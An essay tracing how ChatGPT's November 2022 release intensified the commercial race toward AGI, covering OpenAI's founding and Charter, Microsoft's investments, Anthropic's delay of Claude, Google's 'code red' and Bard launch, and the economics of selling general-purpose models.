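# How the release of ChatGPT increased market pressure to build artificial general intelligence

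## The pursuit of AGI before ChatGPT

The San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. The chatbot, which answers typed questions and requests in ordinary language, had 100 million users within two months, according to the technology news site GeekWire. Rival developers, investors and business customers changed their plans in response, and in the following years more companies said they meant to build and sell artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. ChatGPT's success added to the market pressure on developers, meaning the customers, revenue, investment or staff that each one expects to lose if rivals offer better models sooner. A few organisations had been pursuing AGI, and competing over it, for years before their work had a mass market.

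### The basic terms

Companies and researchers define AGI in different ways. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines it in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". AGI later became a legal term in OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0% to 100% on the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. The two definitions can give different results, since a system might do most paid office work and still fail at something any adult can do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects definitions based on matching humans or being able to do everything, arguing that human cognition is itself not very general. It favors measuring how fast a system adapts to new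 tasks.

A generative model is trained on large amounts of data to produce new text, images, code or other content. DALL-E 2, for example, generates images from written descriptions. A large language model is a generative model trained to predict how a passage of text continues. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make its predictions more accurate. Developers can then adapt a model like OpenAI's GPT-3 to many tasks, such as translating text, correcting grammar or drafting letters.

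Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train models, run experiments and serve users. OpenAI had little of it in mid-2017, when it owned 600 graphics chips. Scaling means improving models by increasing compute, data and model size together. The largest version of GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, a year later, had 175 billion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes most of the earlier gains in capability to scaling, and puts the current cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. This cost explains much of what happened to the organisations that wanted to build AGI.

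### Google, DeepMind and the founding of OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general-purpose AI. It had no significant product when Google bought it in January 2014. Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, reported that Google had beaten Facebook to the deal and agreed to set up an ethics board for the technology. Reported prices ranged from $400 million to $650 million. The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, a review of a 2026 book on Hassabis, gives the higher figure and counts Elon Musk among the bidders. It also says DeepMind had done nothing of note by then, though its researchers had already shown a program that taught itself to play Atari games. The bidders were plainly paying for the researchers and what they might go on to build.

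Google's lead worried others. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, and a month later he added that safety should be a "first-class requirement". Altman was in effect arguing for a race, in which careful people should build AI before others did because nobody could prevent it. OpenAI announced itself as a nonprofit that December.

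The founders' emails are public largely because Musk sued Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, in 2024, accusing them of abandoning the nonprofit mission. At the trial in spring 2026, Musk told the jury that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI and that "there was no counterbalance", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, replied that Musk really cared about winning the AI race with Google. The jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits, Fortune (2026) reported. Both sides nevertheless agreed that Google was the organisation to beat, and the 2015 emails, written years before the lawsuit, support this.

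OpenAI competed for money and staff from its first weeks. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wanted them to announce $1 billion to avoid "sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", according to an email quoted in Fortune (2024). He eventually gave $38 million. On launch day, Altman wrote that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers to everyone who had agreed to join OpenAI, and he asked to raise all their salaries by $100,000 to $200,000. Two months later, Musk told Brockman that OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind" if it didn't hire the best people in the world.

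### Why the nonprofit needed investors

In two emails from the summer of 2017, OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, explained why laboratories needed much more computing power to compete. OpenAI (2024) later published the emails as part of its defence against Musk. A big cluster of computers had once let a laboratory run many experiments at the same time, but this was only a modest advantage, so a university group could keep up with Google. By 2017, engineers had learned to use hundreds of chips for a single experiment. Sutskever thought nearly all progress came from running big experiments quickly, and he estimated that the smallest cluster on which a laboratory could compete had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

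He had seen this at first hand when OpenAI tried to train a program to play the video game Dota 2. A single experiment on the simplest form of the game used more than 1,000 processor cores. In July he asked for OpenAI's stock of graphics chips to go from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost $12 million plus $5–6 million a year in running costs. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's two AI laboratories, had about 100,000. He wrote that hardware spending would have to grow exponentially every year, though the total bill for AGI might stay under $10 billion. His list of what the business required began with having the best AI results each year.

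The same email predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years, so it is not a careful forecast. Its prediction of convincing chatbots by 2020 was closer. The email is still very good evidence of how OpenAI's leaders saw their competitive position. They thought that AGI required both hardware and ideas, that Google had far more hardware, and that only large amounts of capital would close the gap.

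That summer the founders, including Musk, agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit arm but could not agree on who would run it. By OpenAI's account, Musk demanded majority equity, full control and the role of chief executive. Musk testified that his majority would have shrunk as new shareholders came in, as it had at his car company, Tesla (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*). Altman testified that the other founders thought no single person should control AGI (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). Musk left the board in February 2018. That December he wrote to his former colleagues: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

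### The Charter's promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, after the quarrel over control and before it took outside investors. It said it was worried about late-stage AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety ...". It therefore made an unusual promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

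The promise to stop competing left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was value-aligned and how likely it was to succeed, and the Charter put off the details to "case-by-case agreements". The clause did not require OpenAI to slow down before the promise took effect. In the next part of the Charter, OpenAI stated that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. This gave OpenAI a safety reason to race until that point.

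The Next Web (2018) reported that OpenAI would back off if another company were on the verge of AGI. The promise was easy to make at the time because, as the article noted, many people regarded AGI as far-fetched science fiction. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which OpenAI issued eight years later, has no such commitment. It says only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and other AGI efforts before going further.

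### Microsoft's first billion, and Anthropic

In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit, which could take investors' money but limited their returns. In July Microsoft invested $1 billion, with an option to invest another billion. In return it received a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing.

Microsoft had been unenthusiastic about OpenAI not long before. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 court documents on the relationship, many of them exhibits that Musk's lawyers had chosen to support his case. In 2017 Microsoft's cloud executives decided that the computing OpenAI wanted for Dota 2 was too expensive, and OpenAI rented it from Google instead. Early in 2018 Harry Shum, Microsoft's head of AI research, wrote that he had seen no immediate breakthrough in AGI when he visited OpenAI. Kevin Scott, the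 chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs".

Scott changed his mind because of Google's lead. In June 2019 he wrote to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Bill Gates that he had examined the gaps between Google's ability to train models and Microsoft's and had become "very, very worried". The email came out in the antitrust case against Google, and *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024) took it as a sign of how spooked Microsoft was by its rivals. Nadella forwarded it to his finance chief, Amy Hood, to explain why he wanted the deal. Gates would have preferred Microsoft to build its own models. Hood pointed out that the cap on profits was larger than 90% of public companies, and that the real money would come from selling cloud computing. In the press release, Altman called AGI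 the most important technological development in human history, but Microsoft's executives told one another that they were investing because a competitor was ahead and OpenAI would be a very large customer.

In 2021 several former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, who had been vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic, a rival company that put safety research at the centre of its purpose and also trained large models. Like OpenAI's founders six years earlier, they worried about how others would build powerful AI and set up another organisation to build it.

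### How models reached users

AI developers were competing with one another, but not yet for public users. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only the smallest of four versions. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that people might use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released the next size in May, the third in August and the full model in November, and studied misuse between releases. The team found people discussing misuse but very little actual misuse. It also conceded that such a model could not be kept secret for long, since students at two universities had already replicated it. Several other laboratories also held back models that year. Altman now calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced, though he credits it with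 leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing successive systems and learning from how people use them.

In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and sold developers access to it. A developer's software sent text to OpenAI and got the model's continuation back. This arrangement let OpenAI earn revenue from the model, watch for misuse and cut off customers. Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3 that September.

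Google was more reserved. In May 2021 it announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, but kept it mostly inside the company. From August 2022, small groups of outsiders could try it in a few narrow demonstrations. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) sorted prominent generative systems from 2018 to 2022 by how much access their developers gave. She found that developers were mostly open until GPT-2 and then grew steadily more closed, especially large companies with powerful models. Google and DeepMind accounted for more of the fully closed systems than anyone else, while OpenAI chose partial access more often than any other company. Her list is not exhaustive, and it doesn't show whether companies withheld models out of caution or to protect commercial secrets.

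AI image generators reached a wide public before AI chatbots did. In 2022 OpenAI let people use DALL-E 2 through a website, and seven months later it opened the model to developers. Midjourney offered an image generator through the chat service Discord. Stability AI meant to release Stable Diffusion in stages, but someone leaked the model's parameters 12 days after the hosted version appeared. Google also had an image generator, Imagen, but did not release it.

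### The year of the release

In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, Nadella emailed his executives that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. In the early 1980s, IBM had sold the personal computer but left the operating system to a small supplier, Microsoft, which came to control the industry. Musk's lawyer produced the email at the trial, where Nadella explained his concern, according to GeekWire. He said Microsoft could not afford two supercomputers, one for OpenAI and one for itself. Every chip it gave OpenAI came out of its own teams' supply, and it was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" for the core technology.

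At the time of the email, the best models had almost no ordinary users, but Nadella already thought that whoever made them might end up holding the most valuable position in computing. He was worried about a partner, and nothing in the email shows that he foresaw a popular chatbot.

OpenAI was under pressure to earn money. Mira Murati, then the vice-president in charge of its applied work and partnerships, wrote in her notes that the goal people cited most often inside the company in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott needed to see that figure before they could justify the next investment, which might be as much as $10 billion. Murati's account of Microsoft's position is secondhand, through Altman, but she wrote it at the time and confirmed the substance under oath. OpenAI was also selling access to GPT-3. These sales and the revenue target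 qualify a claim by the journalist Brian Merchant, in a report for the AI Now Institute, that before DALL-E and ChatGPT OpenAI had no business model and its leaders trusted AGI to supply one, though they may well have trusted in that.

In the autumn of 2022, OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft for billions of dollars, while its language models earned money mainly from developers who built them into their own products. Google was showing its conversational model to a few people at a time. Meta, Facebook's parent company, had made a language model the size of GPT-3 available for download, and Anthropic had no product on sale. People could already talk to a language model for free on the web. Meta had opened a chatbot, BlenderBot 3, to users in the United States in August, and the start-up Character.AI had opened a test version of its service in September. Neither drew nearly as large an audience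 as ChatGPT did in its first two months.

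## What the release revealed, and how Google and Microsoft responded

OpenAI built ChatGPT from an existing model, GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3 that customers were already using. It trained the model to hold a conversation and put it on a free website. Google and Anthropic also had conversational models but had chosen not to release them widely. Rivals therefore learned much more from ChatGPT about its customers than about the technology. Within weeks, Google was moving staff from other work to build a competitor.

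### A chat window for an existing model

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a December 2021 tool that searched the internet and wrote answers to questions, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). WebGPT's conversational layout gave OpenAI's researchers the idea of connecting a similar layout to GPT-3.5. For a while they called the result "Chat with GPT-3.5".

To make the model good at conversation, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback. People wrote examples of good replies and ranked the model's replies from best to worst. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these rankings, then trained the chatbot to produce replies that the second model scored highly. The company had already used this method on models it sold to developers.

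The chatbot did not impress the people who built it. "None of us were that enamored by it," Greg Brockman told Forbes, in an interview quoted by Willison (2025). "It couldn't even do arithmetic," Liam Fedus, one of the researchers, told The Verge, and it often made things up. The team considered releasing a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding, but John Schulman, one of OpenAI's co-founders, wanted to keep it general. Forbes later reported that OpenAI shelved the chatbot that autumn to work on specialised tools. It returned to the chatbot in November, after those tools had failed to catch on with its own staff and image generators like Stable Diffusion had drawn wide attention.

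OpenAI had good reasons to delay ChatGPT. It was already developing GPT-4, a much more capable model, and some of the team wanted to launch something more polished. That month, Meta had taken down Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, after it generated false research. OpenAI had also demonstrated a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier in the year, and almost nobody noticed.

About 50 friends and relatives of the staff had access to the prototype during its trial. Fedus remembers that roughly one in ten used it every day, and two of them, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. The team later saw this as a sign that the product might last, but most of the testers hardly used it.

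### Why OpenAI released it in November

Reuters reported that competition influenced the timing of ChatGPT's release, in a story that Daily Sabah carried in June 2026. Four people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, OpenAI heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and Altman told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. One of the four remembered the change as sudden: "we got to ship this in two weeks."

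The employees who spoke to The Verge on the record gave a gentler account, in which Schulman had the deciding vote and both he and Altman thought it important to get AI into people's hands quickly. But The Verge also cites a New York Times report that some of the team worried competitors would release chatbots first.

These accounts agree on the timing, since Schulman also made his final decision about two weeks before the launch, but they differ on the motive. Neither set of sources is ideal. Reuters' sources were anonymous and spoke during a period of open hostility between OpenAI and Anthropic. The named employees were still working on ChatGPT and had an obvious reason to prefer a story about useful technology reaching the public. The rumours probably influenced the launch date more than the product. Christina Kim, another of the researchers, says that much of the system already existed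 by then and that the team spent most of the last two weeks looking for safety problems.

Nobody at OpenAI prepared for a great success. Altman announced ChatGPT as "an early demo" and "very much a research release", and the company called it a "low-key research preview". Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that some employees ran a betting pool on how many people would use it in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000 (reproduced in Willison, 2023). The Verge describes a poll on the company's messaging system in which most guesses fell between 10,000 and 50,000. One person suggested a million, which colleagues called wildly optimistic. These may be different polls, or one poll that people remember differently, but in both reports nearly everyone guessed far too low.

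OpenAI's directors had no warning of the release. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," former director Helen Toner told a podcast in 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported. She said the same in a recorded deposition played to jurors in Musk's lawsuit, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) notes that Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. Toner had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. Neither is a neutral witness, but their accounts agree, and Toner had given hers two years before the trial.

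The silence is easier to understand if OpenAI's managers really saw ChatGPT as a small demonstration of a model already on sale. Hao and Warzel found that many employees who had not worked on it, including some in safety roles, didn't realise it had been released. Still, the directors were responsible for upholding the Charter, which warned of a competitive race, and they had no say in a release that intensified such a race.

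### The first two months

Users in Japan overloaded the servers within hours of the launch, while the researchers in San Francisco were asleep. For weeks afterwards, visitors often saw only a notice that ChatGPT was at capacity. The launch coincided with NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, where ChatGPT soon became the main topic of conversation. Brockman announced that the service had passed a million users within five days. That was ten times the highest guess in the betting pool, and it took less time than the bet allowed.

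The best-known figure for ChatGPT's early growth, 100 million users in two months, is an estimate that analysts at the bank UBS made from web traffic data. *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (Heaven, 2023) attributes it to "some estimates". The Verge gives more than 30 million users for the same two months. The difference matters when comparing ChatGPT with other fast-growing services, but it would have mattered much less to a competitor in January 2023, because even the lower figure was hundreds of times what most of OpenAI's staff had expected for the launch.

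Schulman told MIT Technology Review that he had expected people to find the chatbot intuitive and had expected it to gain a following, but hadn't foreseen such mainstream popularity. His colleague Sandhini Agarwal thought the staff worked with these models so much that they forgot how surprising outsiders might find them. If so, the same was probably true at Google, whose employees had been able to talk to LaMDA long before the public could.

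### Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude

Anthropic could have released a chatbot before ChatGPT. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 but chose to use it for safety research rather than offer it to the public, as it disclosed in *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023). It began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The same essay says that Anthropic generally does not publish capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress in capabilities, and warns that rapid progress "may trigger competitive races".

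TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, held Claude back about three months before ChatGPT came out because he wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he said. "But it's not totally clear-cut." At a Council on Foreign Relations event, he put the delay at roughly six months and said Anthropic had also been unsure how safe the new technology was. In February 2026 he told an Indian podcast that Anthropic had lost its lead because of the decision, NDTV reported. "Probably the world gained a few months," he said in the same interview, as quoted in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*.

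CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compared the two companies' choices in its 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*. The report is about costly signals, which are statements or actions that hurt the sender if it fails to keep its word. Even a careless company can promise to be careful, but it is less likely to keep the promise if doing so means giving up money. Outsiders therefore have more reason to believe a company that gives up money to keep its promise.

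The report describes four ways in which a signal can be costly. Companies and governments can tie their hands with public commitments that would be embarrassing to break. They can sink costs at the start, for example by building expensive testing facilities. They can accept "installment costs", which they keep paying in the future, or "reducible costs", which they pay at the start but may later recover. CSET classed Anthropic's delay as an installment cost because the company accepted losing future revenue. In CSET's view, the delay showed that Anthropic was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to have caused elsewhere.

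CSET's report was more critical of OpenAI. In March 2023 the company had published a long system card with GPT-4, describing the model's risks and how it had tested for them. CSET thought that researchers had received the card well, but that it did less to convince a wider audience of OpenAI's commitment to safety because ChatGPT had overshadowed it. OpenAI had presumably seen no need for a similar document when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, since GPT-3.5 was already in wide use. But the release led competitors to hurry their products through internal review, which looked very like the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. Toner, who co-wrote the report, was on OpenAI's board when it was published, so she was publicly criticizing a company she helped oversee.

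CSET's reading of Anthropic is open to two objections. First, a decision works as a signal only if others know about it, and Anthropic did not explain its decision publicly until March 2023, when the race it had hoped to avoid was under way. Second, the value of what Anthropic gave up is much clearer in hindsight. TIME thought the delay had probably cost the company billions of dollars, but in the summer of 2022 hardly anyone expected a chatbot to be worth that much, and months later OpenAI's own staff were still betting on fewer than 100,000 users. Amodei may have foreseen more than they did, since he says he feared an arms race. But if Anthropic also doubted that its chatbot was worth much, the delay showed less resolve than knowingly giving up billions would have.

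News of Claude seems to have reached OpenAI even though Anthropic had not released it. People who follow AI safety had long suspected this, and the Reuters story supports them. If the story is right, Claude helped to start the race that Anthropic had held it back to avoid. OpenAI had earlier planned to launch its chatbot in March 2023, so the rumours may have brought the launch forward by about three and a half months, roughly the time Anthropic had gained by not launching in the summer.

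Anthropic's decision not to release Claude probably still delayed the rush compared with releasing it. A public launch in August 2022 would presumably have alarmed OpenAI at least as much as a rumour did in November, and Google would have seen it too. It is much less clear that there was any delay compared with never having trained Claude, because secrecy could not remove the pressure on competitors once they believed the model existed.

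### What competitors learned

Before ChatGPT, no developer had good evidence that ordinary people wanted a general-purpose chatbot. OpenAI had learned what programmers would pay for by selling access to GPT-3, but it had learned little about demand from people who didn't program, and the free chatbots from Meta and Character.AI had stayed small. ChatGPT was also free, and users didn't have to decide in advance whether they wanted it for homework, computer code or letters. Nobody knows for certain which of its qualities made it popular, but this hardly mattered to competitors' planning, because there were now tens of millions of users to compete for.

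People also accepted a product that was often wrong. Some schools banned ChatGPT over cheating, and critics complained of errors and bias, but the number of users kept rising. Galactica had made the same kind of mistake and lasted only a few days, probably in part because the two companies presented their products differently. Meta offered Galactica as an aid to science, where an invented reference defeats the purpose, whereas OpenAI called ChatGPT an experiment and many people used it for drafts and jokes. Nick Turley, who runs the product, later said that early adopters were "very comfortable with the limitations" and knew that they had to check its answers. He added that most people are not engineers and shouldn't have to check. ChatGPT's early success was therefore better evidence that curious early users would tolerate its errors than that everyone else would.

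OpenAI, a small company, had also reached the public before much larger ones. This was especially awkward for Google, whose researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind both the GPT models and LaMDA. After Google announced its own chatbot, Nieva, Konrad and Cai described the company as "playing catch-up in a field it helped create". They recalled that Amazon had surprised Google in a similar way in 2014 with its voice assistant, Alexa. But OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's computers, and a start-up without such a partner could not have served ChatGPT's users for long.

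Releasing its chatbot first also gave OpenAI information that its competitors lacked. Within weeks it was changing ChatGPT in response to complaints, such as that its answers were too long. Google could test LaMDA on its employees, but it had no comparable group of outside users from whom to learn what people would ask.

### Why Google had waited

At a company meeting in December 2022, after ChatGPT's release, Google employees asked whether the company was losing its competitive edge. Jeff Dean, the head of AI, replied that Google faced much more "reputational risk" than OpenAI if it gave people wrong information, and was therefore moving "more conservatively than a small startup". He and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, hinted at similar products in the coming year, according to CNBC's *Google is asking employees to test potential ChatGPT competitors* (2023).

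This argument was reasonable, because people go to a search engine to find out what is true, and they would blame Google for a falsehood they might forgive in an experiment by a company they had never heard of. John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, similarly said later that Google had hesitated because it didn't think the chatbot "was really ready for a product yet", as quoted in ITPro's *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered*. Nieva and colleagues gave less flattering reasons, including past scandals, botched launches and the departure of talented staff.

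Google would have had a reason to wait even if its chatbot had never made a mistake. It earned most of its money from advertisements, many of them beside search results, and Fortune's *Inside Google’s scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business* indicates how much was at stake. Someone who gets an answer from a chatbot may not look at search results, so part of what Google earned from a chatbot would only replace its search revenue. Economists call this the replacement effect, based on Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that a dominant company gains less from a new product than a newcomer does because some of the new sales replace its existing ones.

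A rival's launch can reverse Google's decision to hold back a chatbot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Google's search business earns 100. A chatbot would earn 20, but it would draw people away from search, which would then earn 30 less. Launching would leave Google with 90, so it is better off waiting. Then another company launches a chatbot, and search loses the 30 whatever Google does. Google now has 70 if it waits and 85 if it launches, because its own chatbot would earn 15 in the shared market.

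| | Google waits | Google launches |
|---|---|---|
| No rival has a chatbot | 100 | 100 − 30 + 20 = 90 |
| A rival has already launched one | 100 − 30 = 70 | 100 − 30 + 15 = 85 |

Let L be the income that search loses to chatbots and C the income from Google's own chatbot. As long as Google can prevent the loss by waiting, a launch pays only if C is greater than L. Once a rival has caused the loss, Google loses L whether or not it launches, so a launch pays if C is greater than zero. The chatbot can therefore be worth launching even if it is a worse business than before, as it is in the example. A start-up with no search income to lose compares earning 20 with earning nothing, so it launches straight away.

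Google ends up with 85 in the example, down from 100. A company in this position moves faster to reduce its expected losses, even though it would have preferred the new market not to exist. Dean's argument fits into the same calculation. If R is the expected loss from embarrassing errors, Google should launch when C is greater than R. ChatGPT also seemed to reduce R by showing that many people would put up with mistakes, though Google could not be sure they would be as patient with its own.

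The example simplifies by assuming that search loses the same 30 whether or not Google joins in. A good chatbot might win some of those people back, and a prominent one might teach even more people to stop searching. The loss was also only a forecast, and Google's search revenue rose from about $162 billion in 2022 to about $175 billion in 2023. The evidence that the replacement effect held Google back is circumstantial, since Dean and Hennessy gave quality and reputation as the reasons. Still, the example explains why Google could sensibly wait in November but see a launch as urgent in January, with much the same technology.

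### Google's code red

Soon after ChatGPT's release, Google declared a "code red" and asked its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help, according to Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened*. The phrase came from press reports, but CNBC obtained internal documents about the response. According to one memo, the LaMDA team was to prioritize a response "as a result of ChatGPT" over other projects for the time being, and some employees were to stop attending certain unrelated meetings. The cloud division's project, Atlas, was part of the same effort.

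The memo is some of the best evidence that ChatGPT changed what a rival did, because Google's managers wrote down the cause at the time, in an instruction to their own staff. For many other companies, the most anyone can show is that the release "probably pushed others to deployment", as an article carried by the AI Now Institute puts it.

Google gave its staff 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT, Quartz reported, citing WIRED's interviews with more than 50 current and former employees. Sissie Hsiao, who led the work, brought together about 100 people from across the company. She wanted "quality over speed, but fast".

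By late January, Google employees were testing a chatbot called Apprentice Bard, which ran on LaMDA, and a new search page with suggested questions in place of the "I'm Feeling Lucky" button. Google's teams also compared LaMDA with ChatGPT. According to one document, ChatGPT would have passed the interview for a junior programming job at Google. In another, the two models were given a riddle about three women in a room, two of whom have just given birth, who are then joined by the children's fathers. LaMDA correctly counted seven people, and ChatGPT counted five. Google lacked a finished product and the willingness to release one, but these examples suggest that its technology was not far behind. They are too few to settle which model was better.

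### Three days in February 2023

In early February, Pichai told investors that the public would be able to use Google's newest language models "very soon". On 6 February he announced Bard, an "experimental conversational A.I. service", which would go to "trusted testers" first and to the public within weeks. *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (Bove, 2023) described a company that had to move fast to keep up with OpenAI. ITPro said it was unknown whether ChatGPT had hastened the announcement, and noted that other reports had pointed to a launch in May. The memo and the 100-day order leave little doubt that ChatGPT did hasten it.

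The choice of day also suggests haste, because Microsoft was due to present a new version of its Bing search engine on the Tuesday. Microsoft had agreed in January to invest a reported $10 billion more in OpenAI, and was already building OpenAI's technology into its Office software. The new Bing could answer questions in conversation and draw on current web pages, but only a limited number of people could use it at first.

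Microsoft was nearly in the position of the start-up in the invented example. Bing had a few per cent of the world's searches, so a chatbot that damaged the search business would mostly damage Google's. Microsoft told investors that each percentage point it gained of the search advertising market would add $2 billion in revenue. Nadella told the Financial Times that week that profit from search was a bonus for Microsoft, while Google had to defend all of it. He expected the margins on search to keep falling from then on.

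He was even more direct in an interview with The Verge. He called Google the 800-pound gorilla of search, hoped that it would come out and show that it could dance, and added, "I want people to know that we made them dance." The remark shows that he expected Google to react and was pleased at the thought, though a boast on the day of a product launch doesn't prove that he had a detailed plan. Less than a year earlier he had worried that Microsoft would become too dependent on OpenAI, and now OpenAI's model had given him his best chance in years against Google.

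An advertisement for Bard showed it answering a question with the false claim that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had taken them years before. Alphabet's shares fell by about 8% that Wednesday, which took roughly $100 billion off the company's value. Hsiao later called the error "an innocent mistake".

Dean's warning about reputational risk had come true almost immediately. ChatGPT had been making similar errors for ten weeks, while OpenAI grew more famous. Investors may also have been reacting to the new Bing, which had appeared the day before and made Google look behind. The fall in the share price gave Google's managers reason both to be more careful and to move faster, since a bad launch or the appearance of losing could lower the company's value.

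*Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023) draws on CNBC's reporting to describe a company meeting on 2 March where employees asked about Bard. One called the demonstration "demoralizing", and another thought that launching AI looked like "a knee-jerk reaction without a strategy". Pichai disagreed and said that Google had been working on AI for a long time. Someone else asked why the first big use for a model that is bad at facts should be search, where people look for true information. "Bard is not search," replied Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, though he admitted that Google couldn't stop people from using it that way.

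Bard opened to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT's release. The new Bing had already produced some alarming conversations, but Microsoft kept it running with tighter limits. Bing drew a lot of attention but took very little of Google's share of search. By October 2023, when Nadella testified in the US government's antitrust case against Google, he was worried that AI might further strengthen Google's hold on search.

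### The merger of Google's laboratories

Google made a larger change in April 2023, when Pichai merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. They had worked separately since Google bought DeepMind in 2014, each with its own research programmes and large models. Demis Hassabis became head of the combined laboratory, Google DeepMind, and Dean became chief scientist.

Having two separate laboratories made some sense while research was the main product, because they could follow different ideas and one might succeed where the other failed. It made less sense once Google wanted to build a single leading model quickly, since each laboratory had been using scarce chips and senior researchers on projects that partly duplicated the other's. The merged group began building one family of models, called Gemini. Former and current employees described tension between the teams, anxiety over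 who would get computing power, and tighter control over what researchers could publish.

Google presented Gemini in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT, and reported that the model beat OpenAI's technology on most of the standard tests. It later renamed Bard Gemini. DeepMind, which its founders had set up to build general-purpose AI, was now responsible for the model behind Google's main consumer products. Google took about two more years to put OpenAI under similar pressure. Axios (2025) reported that Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI in December 2025, partly because of Google.

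## Why competition for customers rewards general capability

Google merged its laboratories so that one family of models could serve its search engine, office software and cloud customers. The other leading developers also put most of their effort into general models. This connects selling AI products with building AGI, and could do so even if nobody at a company cared about AGI. A company that trains one general model can sell it in many markets. If customers can switch suppliers easily, they will tend to choose the model that does their work best, so an improvement in general capability wins business in several markets at once. The revenue then helps pay for a more capable model.

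Two economic studies let us check much of this reasoning. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from Microsoft's cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to hundreds of models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) follows the models on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. Both measure use in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write and that sellers charge for. OpenRouter attracts buyers who want to be able to switch models, so competition there is especially strong. Its data leave out ChatGPT's own users and large companies with negotiated contracts.

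### One model for many markets

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general model costs 100 to train and would earn 15 in each of ten markets. No single market would justify the expense, but together they bring in 150. An improvement that raises earnings by a fifth in every market is worth 30 to the model's owner but only 3 to a company that serves one market. The model's owner can therefore afford to spend ten times as much on it.

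OpenRouter sorts its traffic into twelve uses, including programming, law, health, marketing and trivia, and general models compete in all of them. At the end of 2025, Google's models led in just over half. Programmers had mostly preferred Anthropic's models until Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025.

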